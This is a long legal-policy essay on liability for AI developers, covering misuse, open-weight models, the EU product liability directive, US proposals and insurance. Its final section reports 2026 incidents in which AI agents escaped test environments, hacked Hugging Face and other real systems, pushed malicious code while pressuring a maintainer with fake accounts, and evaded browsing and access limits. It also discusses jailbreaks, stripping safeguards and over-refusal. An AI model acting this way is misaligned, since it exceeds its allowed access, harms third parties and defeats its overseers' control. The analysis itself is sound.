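In two decisions two years apart, the New Jersey Supreme Court reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether a manufacturer is liable for undiscoverable dangers.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers who had become ill from asbestos argued that the manufacturers should have warned them. The manufacturers replied that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. The court held that this was no defense, even if it was true. It reasoned that the businesses and customers who benefited from asbestos should bear the cost of the injuries instead of the workers. It also expected that working out what scientists could have discovered decades earlier would be expensive and would confuse juries. Finally, it reasoned that knowledge of a product's dangers depends partly on how much the industry spends on safety research, so manufacturers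 that must pay for harm from undiscovered hazards will spend more on looking for them.

The obvious objection to liability for unknowable dangers is that nobody can take precautions against them or set a sensible price for insuring against them. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the plaintiff's teeth had turned gray because she took an antibiotic as a small child. The court confined *Beshada* to its circumstances and judged the drug company by the knowledge that was reasonably available when it sold the drug. But it held the company to the standard of an expert in the field and made it prove that the information had not been available.

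Most American courts are closer to *Feldman*. California, where many leading developers are based, requires warnings only about risks that were known or that the best available science could have revealed. Under this constructive knowledge rule, developer C cannot avoid liability simply because it never looked for a risk. Courts have long treated manufacturers as knowing what reasonable tests would have shown, notably in the asbestos case *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973).

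*Beshada*'s reasoning about incentives is stronger for AI than it was for antibiotics. Doctors and universities study drugs independently, but much of what is known about a new model's capabilities comes from the company that trained it, often before outsiders have access. If the whole industry tests too little, a dangerous capability may seem to have been impossible to discover when in fact nobody had tested for it properly.

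### Misuse and modification

Manufacturers must usually design for foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs and drive cars into trees, and a court will not excuse a defective chair or car merely because the manufacturer never meant anyone to do so. The misuse can also be someone else's deliberate wrongdoing. In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), an entertainer at a Nevada casino was wearing an oversized mask of George H. W. Bush when someone pushed him, and the weight of the mask injured his neck. The Nevada Supreme Court let him sue the maker over the lack of a safety harness, because a jury could find that such an attack was foreseeable.

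Courts are much less willing to hold a manufacturer liable when a criminal uses a product that works as it should. A sharp knife, for example, is not defective just because it can cut people. A developer will compare its model to the knife, and the plaintiff will answer that many models, unlike knives, already refuse some requests. Working safeguards in other developers' models are good evidence that a reasonable alternative design was available.

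In a pending Florida case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Not knowing a customer's plans is a strong defense against a claim of aiding and abetting, but a weaker one against a claim of defective design, where the plaintiff needs to show only that this kind of misuse was foreseeable.

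Modification by users matters most for open-weight models, because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a 17-year-old worker injured his hand when it went through the hole. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer is not liable when a customer destroys a key safety feature, even if that was foreseeable. The same court softened the rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a teenager lost his hand in a meat grinder whose guard somebody had removed. It held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of a foreseeable modification even if it is not liable for the design.

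Under *Robinson*, the developer of an open-weight model has a strong defense if someone removes the model's safeguards. Other states put more emphasis on whether the modification was foreseeable, and for open-weight models it nearly always is. A warning would do little to protect the hospital, because the attacker would be the one reading it.

### Is a model a product?

The *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, and includes other things, such as electricity, when they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to tangible property. A model is intangible, and customers of a hosted model never receive a copy of it. Courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and information as products, which is why the readers poisoned by the mushroom guide lost. Courts have split over social media. In 2023, a California court compared Facebook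 to a service, while a federal court in the same state let claims about the design of several platforms go ahead.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit over her son's suicide, also produced the best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims, in the same order that left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. She held that the Character.AI app, on which users talk to artificial characters, was a product insofar as the claims arose from its design, but not insofar as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She counted as design the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

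The distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its design affects people mostly through the words it generates. A missing age check is clearly a design choice, but if a model gives a poisoner accurate instructions, the plaintiff will blame the training and the lack of a filter, and the developer will say the complaint is really about information.

Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and helped to integrate it into the app, which could make Google liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. She also accused Google of aiding and abetting. Conway held that internal reports by Google employees on the dangers of its models could support an inference that Google actually knew the app was defective. Conway had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and the case settled before a jury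 could test them.

The main litigation is now in San Francisco. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. It also reports an allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This allegation resembles an argument about alternative design.

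*Raine v. OpenAI* is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 the court coordinated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, whose suits also name Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court had apparently not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a defective product or set a trial date for the Raines.

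All these suits concern people whom a chatbot allegedly harmed or encouraged in conversation. The courts may decide whether a chatbot is a product without deciding much about liability when someone uses one to attack a hospital.

### Harms that never involve a product on the market

Product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. A developer that uses a model only inside its own company has not distributed it, so if the model breaks out of a test and damages someone else's computers, the victim will probably have to prove negligence. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a real case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

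If criminals steal a model's weights and use them for an attack, the developer can say that it never supplied that copy to anyone. The victims could still argue that the developer was negligent in securing the weights.

It is harder to tell whether a free release counts as commercial distribution. A company that offers a free chatbot to attract paying customers is distributing it commercially, like a shop that gives out samples. A university laboratory or volunteer group that publishes weights for other researchers probably is not. Some of the most capable open-weight models come from large companies that give them away but hope to earn money in other ways, and courts have not yet decided how to treat these releases.

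### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has answered several of these questions in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a product that is substantially modified, including through a software update, counts as new.

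The directive counts software as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and its preamble mentions AI systems. It treats software developers as manufacturers. The preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so European courts may face the same problem as Judge Conway when a model's words cause the harm.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to learn after release. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose design lets a product develop unexpected behavior should "remain liable for behaviour that causes harm."

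Product liability applies less clearly to misuse. When a hacker exploits a security flaw in a defective product, the hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. But the hospital's attacker used a working model to commit a crime, rather than exploiting a flaw that made the model unsafe for its user. Developers have a good argument that this use was not foreseeable, because one passage of the preamble describes foreseeable use as "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour," which would exclude the attacker's conduct. However, that passage explains a rule about malfunctions, so a court might not apply it to every claim.

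The directive allows only individuals to recover, and only for certain losses: death, bodily injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work. The patients could therefore claim for their injuries, but the hospital could not claim for its computers. The directive also does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, although victims may still sue under other laws.

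The rules on evidence may matter more than the definition of a defect. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, and the manufacturer may have to compile new documents. If it fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or obviously malfunctions in normal use.

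Another presumption, which seems well suited to AI, applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the damage. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make the case difficult. A manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and good test records would help a developer do so.

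The directive treats unknowable dangers much as *Feldman* does. Under the development-risk defense, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew, and it is stricter than the American negligence standard that Choi describes. If an academic group has published a method that would have revealed the defect, but practitioners haven't yet adopted it, developer D could lose in Europe and win in the United States.

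The defense can also weaken over time. It covers the period in which the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to supply updates. The developer of a hosted model therefore seems to be responsible for keeping up with new discoveries for as long as it runs the model. A member state can also remove the defense for particular types of product if it can justify this on public-interest grounds, which would allow it to adopt something like the *Beshada* rule for AI.

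### Open source and upstream developers under the directive

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear whether an open-weight model counts as such software. According to a European Commission comparison of legal definitions, the EU AI Act's provision on open models refers to publicly available weights, whereas the directive's preamble describes software with openly shared source code. Many developers publish weights but not the code or data they used in training. Commercial activity also includes supplying free products for economic reasons, so the directive may well cover a large company that gives away weights to promote its cloud services.

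A business that builds a non-commercial open-source model into a product it sells can be liable for the model's defects, but the people who published the model cannot.

Commercial suppliers of models have less protection. Suppose a startup builds an assistant for patients on a model it buys from a large developer, and a defect in the model causes the assistant to recommend a fatal dose. The patient's family can sue both companies for the full amount, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the family. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the problem came from the startup's design or instructions. A company that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes a manufacturer itself.

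The directive largely excludes internal use and theft, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a growing debate over who is responsible when AI agents cause harm during testing. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the center-right group, replied that the AI Act is already a full set of rules.

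### Two American proposals

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. The bill would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds on which a developer would be liable: failing to use reasonable care in design (plainly a negligence standard), failing to give adequate warnings, breaking an express warranty, and selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product.

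Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within four years. The bill would also cover harm that happened before its enactment, and Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this could raise due process concerns. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. The bill appears to have made no progress since its introduction.

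The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (July 2026) is a model bill that has no legal force until a state legislature enacts it. It covers only frontier models, defined as models that can do several kinds of cognitive task and could cause death or other serious harm without meaningful human control. This makes it narrower than the AI LEAD Act, but it goes further on questions that courts find difficult. It would treat a model's outputs as part of the product, whether or not anyone foresaw them, so the distinction between design and expression in *Garcia* would matter much less. It would also bar developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

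The model bill also reverses the *Robinson* rule for many open-weight models. A developer would stop being the manufacturer only if it proved that someone else's alteration caused the harm and that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen that alteration. Routine fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) would not count, nor would any modification that the developer should have known its release would make possible. People regularly remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so few developers could honestly say they had not expected this.

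To decide whether a model is defective, courts would apply the usual doctrines and also consider the developer's safeguards, security and testing, which includes capability evaluations and attempts to remove the safeguards. Developers would have to keep the relevant records for at least six years, and if they failed to produce them, the court could infer that the missing records were unfavorable. A developer that never tested would find it harder to defend itself under this provision, whereas its ignorance might protect it under a knowledge standard.

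The model bill might also cover some cases of internal use and theft. It applies to harm to a state's residents, treats a company that runs a model for its own use as a deployer, and makes the protection of weights a factor in deciding whether the model was defective. But it relies on each state's existing product liability law, which may still require that someone distributed the product.

Even under this bill, liability depends mostly on whether the developer's safeguards and tests were reasonable. Developer D would have a good case if it had followed the state of the art, though it would not be guaranteed to win. A legislature that wanted D to pay even if its precautions were reasonable would need a stricter rule, such as the one courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities like blasting.

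## Should a careful developer still pay when its model is misused?

People who blast rock with dynamite must pay when the debris hits someone, even if they took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Under the American Law Institute's current definition, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. If releasing a powerful model qualified, developer D, which tested its model carefully and found nothing, could still have to compensate the patients hurt in the attack on the hospital. No American court appears to have applied the rule to the release of a model.

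Two law professors disagree about whether courts should make a careful developer pay when its model is misused. Gabriel Weil would treat the development of frontier models, the most capable ones, like blasting, where a company is liable for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, who co-wrote van der Merwe et al. (2024), would keep negligence as the main rule and adapt it.

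### The case for treating a release like blasting

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who runs a person over. The court considers whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a heavy vehicle. Economists use "level of care" for how cautiously people drive and "level of activity" for how much they drive. In Weil's view, negligence law controls care but largely ignores activity.

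He expects courts to treat models the same way. Suppose a company does all the standard safety training and testing, and a user then tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards and runs a huge scam with it. The company would probably win in court, even if its own engineers had expected the safeguards to fail. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Weil's *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript of July 2026, goes further and argues that some harms come from behavior "that current science cannot predict or prevent," so a court cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take.

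Weil thinks that a duty to follow best practices has the same weakness. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic said that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and the shortfall contributed to the harm. Weil noted that Anthropic also described AI safety in the letter as a nascent field whose best practices were still a subject of original research. A developer could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model when it should have waited. Strict liability would make the developer consider waiting, because it would have to pay for the harm even if it had followed best practices.

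Weil (2025) adds in *The Case for AI Liability* that unhappy customers can switch to a competitor, but people like the hospital's patients never chose the model and can't put pressure on its developer by leaving. He also argues that liability works even when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, since the developer pays only if someone gets hurt. An English court made a similar argument in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a haystack. The court said that the use of a machine "ought to be suppressed" if its profits cannot cover the damage it does.

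When the harm comes from misuse, precedent is mostly against Weil. Courts apply the doctrine to people who carry out a dangerous activity, and have generally refused to extend it to companies that sell dangerous things. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, the Oregon Supreme Court held that the danger must lie in the activity itself and not in improper use of a product. The stranger who attacks the hospital resembles the blaster, while the developer looks more like the company that sold the dynamite. Dangerous capabilities will also become more common as more companies build powerful models, which will make the "common usage" test harder to pass.

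A legislature could override both obstacles, so it still matters whether strict liability would be a good rule.

### Can a decision to release be negligent?

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underrates negligence, because a court can find that releasing a dangerous model was careless in itself. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a suit over a diet drug in which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if nobody can play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, nobody should play there at all.

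Ramakrishnan accepts that courts refuse to second-guess some risky choices, but he attributes this partly to social norms. People accept that a driver may take the scenic route, but not that a company may release a model despite a significant risk of dangerous behavior just because the behavior is hard to predict. Jurors would probably have little sympathy for a company that made this argument, and might award punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had made it. When the Raines sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

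This reply is more convincing for malfunction than for misuse. A model that helps millions of people is not too harmful for anyone to use, even if some of its users are criminals. The cricket club in *Bolton* won because balls were so rarely hit out of the ground. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, so that developers are not deterred from offering useful capabilities. The hospital's patients might therefore have a valid claim in theory that never reaches a jury. In that case, Weil would be largely right about the outcome even though he was wrong about the doctrine.

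### Linking the fault to the harm

To win a negligence suit against developer C, which never tested its model, the patients must prove that a test would have revealed the capability and that C would then have withheld the model or protected it better. Weil argues that victims will often be unable to prove this because models are so opaque.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the rules on causation when those rules would shut out a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. If a manufacturer leaves out a warning, for example, many courts presume that the buyer would have heeded it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not go back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court made the defendant pay full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998),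 Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it.

The patients could use Calabresi's reasoning against C. If skipping the test was careless because it made attacks more likely, then the fact that an attack happened is evidence that skipping the test helped cause it.

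Even under strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that the attacker used C's model. This is especially hard with open-weight models, because the developer has no logs of their use. Ramakrishnan suspects that judges who are unsure about causation would covertly keep considering fault under strict liability, or would dismiss more cases.

### Benefits that the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that the developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, or makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. A fully general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept that.

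Ramakrishnan is also concerned about how strict liability would affect a model's everyday answers. Many people ask about safe and unsafe doses of common medicines. A strictly liable developer would pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm but would earn almost nothing extra from the answers that kept people safe, so it would probably train the model to refuse too often. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the information was unjustified. Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as a likely precedent, since fear of liability seems to have driven some manufacturers out of the market before Congress protected them.

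Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its developers believe, they and their customers can afford to pay for the harm, and liability will slow them down only when the expected harm approaches the benefits. If a model has benefits that nobody pays for, Weil adds, the government can subsidize it through grants, tax credits or prizes.

Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change how the model answers a particular question. The developer would keep the subsidy whether or not the model refused, and refusing would still avoid the risk of a lawsuit. To change the model's answers, the government would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, which would take a great deal of expertise.

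Legislators could avoid some of these problems by limiting strict liability to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, which would exempt the efficient email tool. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the line clearly. If the ability to attack a power grid without human help counts, it is unclear whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or even simple code, should count too. He thinks the only sensible way to decide is to weigh the risk of a release against the reasons for it, which is what negligence law already does. The answer may also change over time, because once many models can carry out cyberattacks, releasing another one may help defenders more than attackers.

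Drawing lines seems manageable, since statutes often set somewhat arbitrary ones. California and New York already define the catastrophic harms that frontier developers must plan for, and a strict liability statute could use similar definitions. The point about defenders is harder to answer, because the hospital's engineers need much the same skill as the person attacking them. There is little evidence on how much useful help a strictly liable developer would withhold.

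### The toolmakers' argument

The technology industry makes a simpler argument. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that funds AI startups, says the law should presume that the user is liable for what a model produces at the user's request. A victim could overcome the presumption if the developer was clearly responsible, for instance because it designed the product to break the law.

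The guide argues that toolmakers cannot stop all misuse without making their tools much less useful. An application may refuse illegal requests by default but comply after repeated manipulation. To bring that risk close to zero, the company might have to restrict how users phrase requests, block whole categories of content, or make the application's answers more generic.

This position serves the interests of a16z and the companies it invests in, because its proposals would cut those companies' legal costs and leave more of the losses with victims. For example, the firm wants lawmakers to consider capping damages, and it wants each defendant to pay only its own share. If a jury found the hospital's attacker 90% at fault and the developer 10%, and nobody could find the attacker, the patients could collect only 10% of their losses. The firm says it also has a strong reason to want a market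 that the public trusts, because its funds last 10 to 20 years, and that may be true.

The argument is a good objection to a rule that blames developers for every misuse, but it does not refute Weil's position, because he never claims that developers can prevent all misuse. Companies that use explosives cannot make their work perfectly safe either, and strict liability makes them pay for the harm that still results. Even Ramakrishnan, who worries about tools being severely limited, calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for enabling misuse.

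### When the harm is larger than the company

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a harm is too large for the company to pay for. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in harm. The risk is 2% with no safety program, and the developer can choose among three programs that reduce it to different levels.

The table shows what each choice would cost a strictly liable developer and society. The developer's expected liability is the risk multiplied by the $5 billion it could pay. Society's total is the cost of the program plus the risk multiplied by the full $200 billion.

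| Safety program | Remaining risk | Developer's expected liability | Developer's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer chooses the $10 million program because its total cost to the company, $60 million, is the lowest. Society would be much better off with the $200 million program, but most of that benefit would go to people whom the bankrupt company could not have compensated.

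Ramakrishnan claims that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the two more expensive programs, because a company that takes reasonable care can escape liability. His numbers support this only for the $50 million program. If the law clearly requires that program, a developer that adopts it pays $50 million and owes nothing after a catastrophe. Falling short would cost it at least $60 million, so it complies.

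If the law requires the $200 million program, the developer still chooses the $10 million program, as it would under strict liability. The cheaper program and the $50 million of expected liability total only $60 million. A higher chance of winning in court cannot change this choice, because it can save at most the $50 million, which is less than the extra $190 million that compliance costs.

Uncertainty about the standard also weakens the incentive to adopt the $50 million program. Suppose the developer is sure to lose in court with the $10 million program but might win with the $50 million program. The $50 million program is then worth choosing only if the chance of winning is above 60%.

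The developer's wealth matters more than the choice of rule. In this example, a company chooses the $200 million program once it has more than $37.5 billion under strict liability, or more than $30 billion under a clear negligence standard set at that level. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts the net assets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. For them, either rule would be enough in this example, though not for a catastrophe costing trillions. If the developer meets a $50 million negligence standard and the catastrophe happens anyway, victims get nothing, whereas under strict liability they could divide up to $5 billion.

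Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that better testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin. They can't make that case under strict liability, so decisions may fall to people who are less attentive to legal risk.

Weil agrees that ordinary damages do not deter harms too large for a company to pay for. His main solution is to award punitive damages after near misses, which are smaller harms that could easily have been catastrophes. By his reasoning, if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most a company could insure against, but if there are 10, they can cover one only 10 times larger. For the developer with $5 billion, near misses would have to be at least 40 times as common as the $200 billion catastrophe. Punitive damages usually require malice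 or recklessness, so awarding them against a careful developer would be unusual.

### Capped liability backed by insurance

Another solution is to make developers buy insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes strict liability for AI incidents that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Liability would be exclusive to the developer, so other companies in the supply chain would not pay. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance up to the cap.

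Nuclear power is the precedent for making a careful developer pay. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Harm caused by outsiders is the closest nuclear equivalent to misuse of a model, and operators also remain liable for it if they failed to take adequate security measures.

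Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. If the cap is well above the company's assets and insurance is compulsory, the company bears more of the cost than it did before. Without a cap, the premiums would be prohibitive. Insurance also replaces a small risk of ruin with a regular premium, which matters if the companies that move fastest are the ones that most underestimate the danger. Insurers have reasons to inspect their customers and fund safety research, as they do in the nuclear industry.

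Trout, who now works at an AI insurance company, estimates in his 2025 article that commercial insurers could cover no more than about $20 billion for one company. If the developer in Ramakrishnan's example had to carry that much coverage, at premiums exactly equal to the expected payout, the three safety programs would cost it $210 million, $150 million and $220 million including premiums, leaving its own assets aside. It would choose the $50 million program, which is better for society than its choice without insurance but still not the best of the three. Getting it to spend more on safety would take much more coverage, and Trout expects governments to handle losses that private insurers cannot.

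This calculation assumes that the insurer can tell which program the developer chose. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) doubts that insurers could, judging by their record with cyberattacks. Victims kept many attacks secret, so insurers had little data, and a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. Insurers assessed customers with questionnaires that missed important technical details, and set most premiums by revenue or industry. They also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked. If an AI insurer set premiums by revenue, the developer would pay the same premium whatever it spent on safety, so spending nothing would be cheapest.

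Schwarcz and Wolff also fear that insurers would help developers limit their liability without making their models safer. Cyber insurers, for example, often brought in lawyers early to keep information about an incident out of later lawsuits. But Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make a standard safeguard of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

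Trout proposes avoiding a market like the one for cyber insurance, where insurers that ask too many questions lose customers to less demanding competitors. He would encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally owned by the developers, that covers only catastrophic risks. This would remove the pressure to demand less of customers. The insurer would still have to find out which safeguards work, and in that respect AI still looks more like cybersecurity than nuclear power.

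Weil rejects the nuclear cap for a related reason. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make a frontier model safe, so safety depends more on the threat of liability. A cap makes sense to him only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. His objection is strongest for the largest companies. A $20 billion cap is four times what the developer in the example could pay, but it would excuse a company like Alphabet from paying most of a $200 billion loss.

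For now, insurers are mostly trying to avoid the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies also exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which could leave some of the worst cyberattacks uncovered.

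This is a serious problem for Logue (2026), whose *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* takes a position between Weil's and Ramakrishnan's. He would impose strict liability only where someone can reduce the risk that remains after reasonable care and someone can insure it. A developer can probably reduce the risk of cyberattacks by improving its safeguards, but it may struggle to find an insurer. But Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, since a company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little reason to buy coverage. If they are right, an insurance market could take a long time to develop unless a legislature imposes strict liability first.

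## Who is liable when an AI agent does harm that no person intended?

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that carries out a long task without asking for approval at each step. Suppose a company asks an agent to compare the prices of medical supplies. The agent breaks into a hospital's computers to see what the hospital pays, and the computers shut down. The company only wanted a price list and the agent's developer only wanted to sell a useful product, so neither had the guilty mind that an intent-based standard requires.

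In 2026, AI agents broke into real computers several times. The incidents apparently injured nobody, but they are the best available test of how each standard would work.

### What the agents did in 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and cut the models off from the internet, except for one link through third-party software. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the models found a flaw in that software on July 9 and used it to get online. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face's systems. They carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days.

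OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

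In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

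In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed an Australian government health site and interacted with US government systems in ways it called unusual, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). The agents accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website, according to a Nextgov headline linked from *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The reported harm was access to data, and there was no sign of damage to computers.

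Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes milder behavior, some of it on US government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used URL shorteners to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

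### Hacking law requires intentional access

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. A Justice Department policy quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute for a charge when an AI agent does harm that no person intended.

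Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggest that a person could be criminally liable for harm they didn't intend an AI agent to do. Under one provision, a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization is guilty if they recklessly cause damage. They argue that disabling a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the internet may be reckless.

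Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional, and apparently nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. The statute also defines damage as impairment of data or systems, so merely reading files may not count.

The firm's best precedent, *United States v. Morris* (1991), has the same weakness. An appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-replicating program had crashed computers across the country. Morris had not meant to cause damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's computers. A developer whose agent escapes from a test did not intend even the entry.

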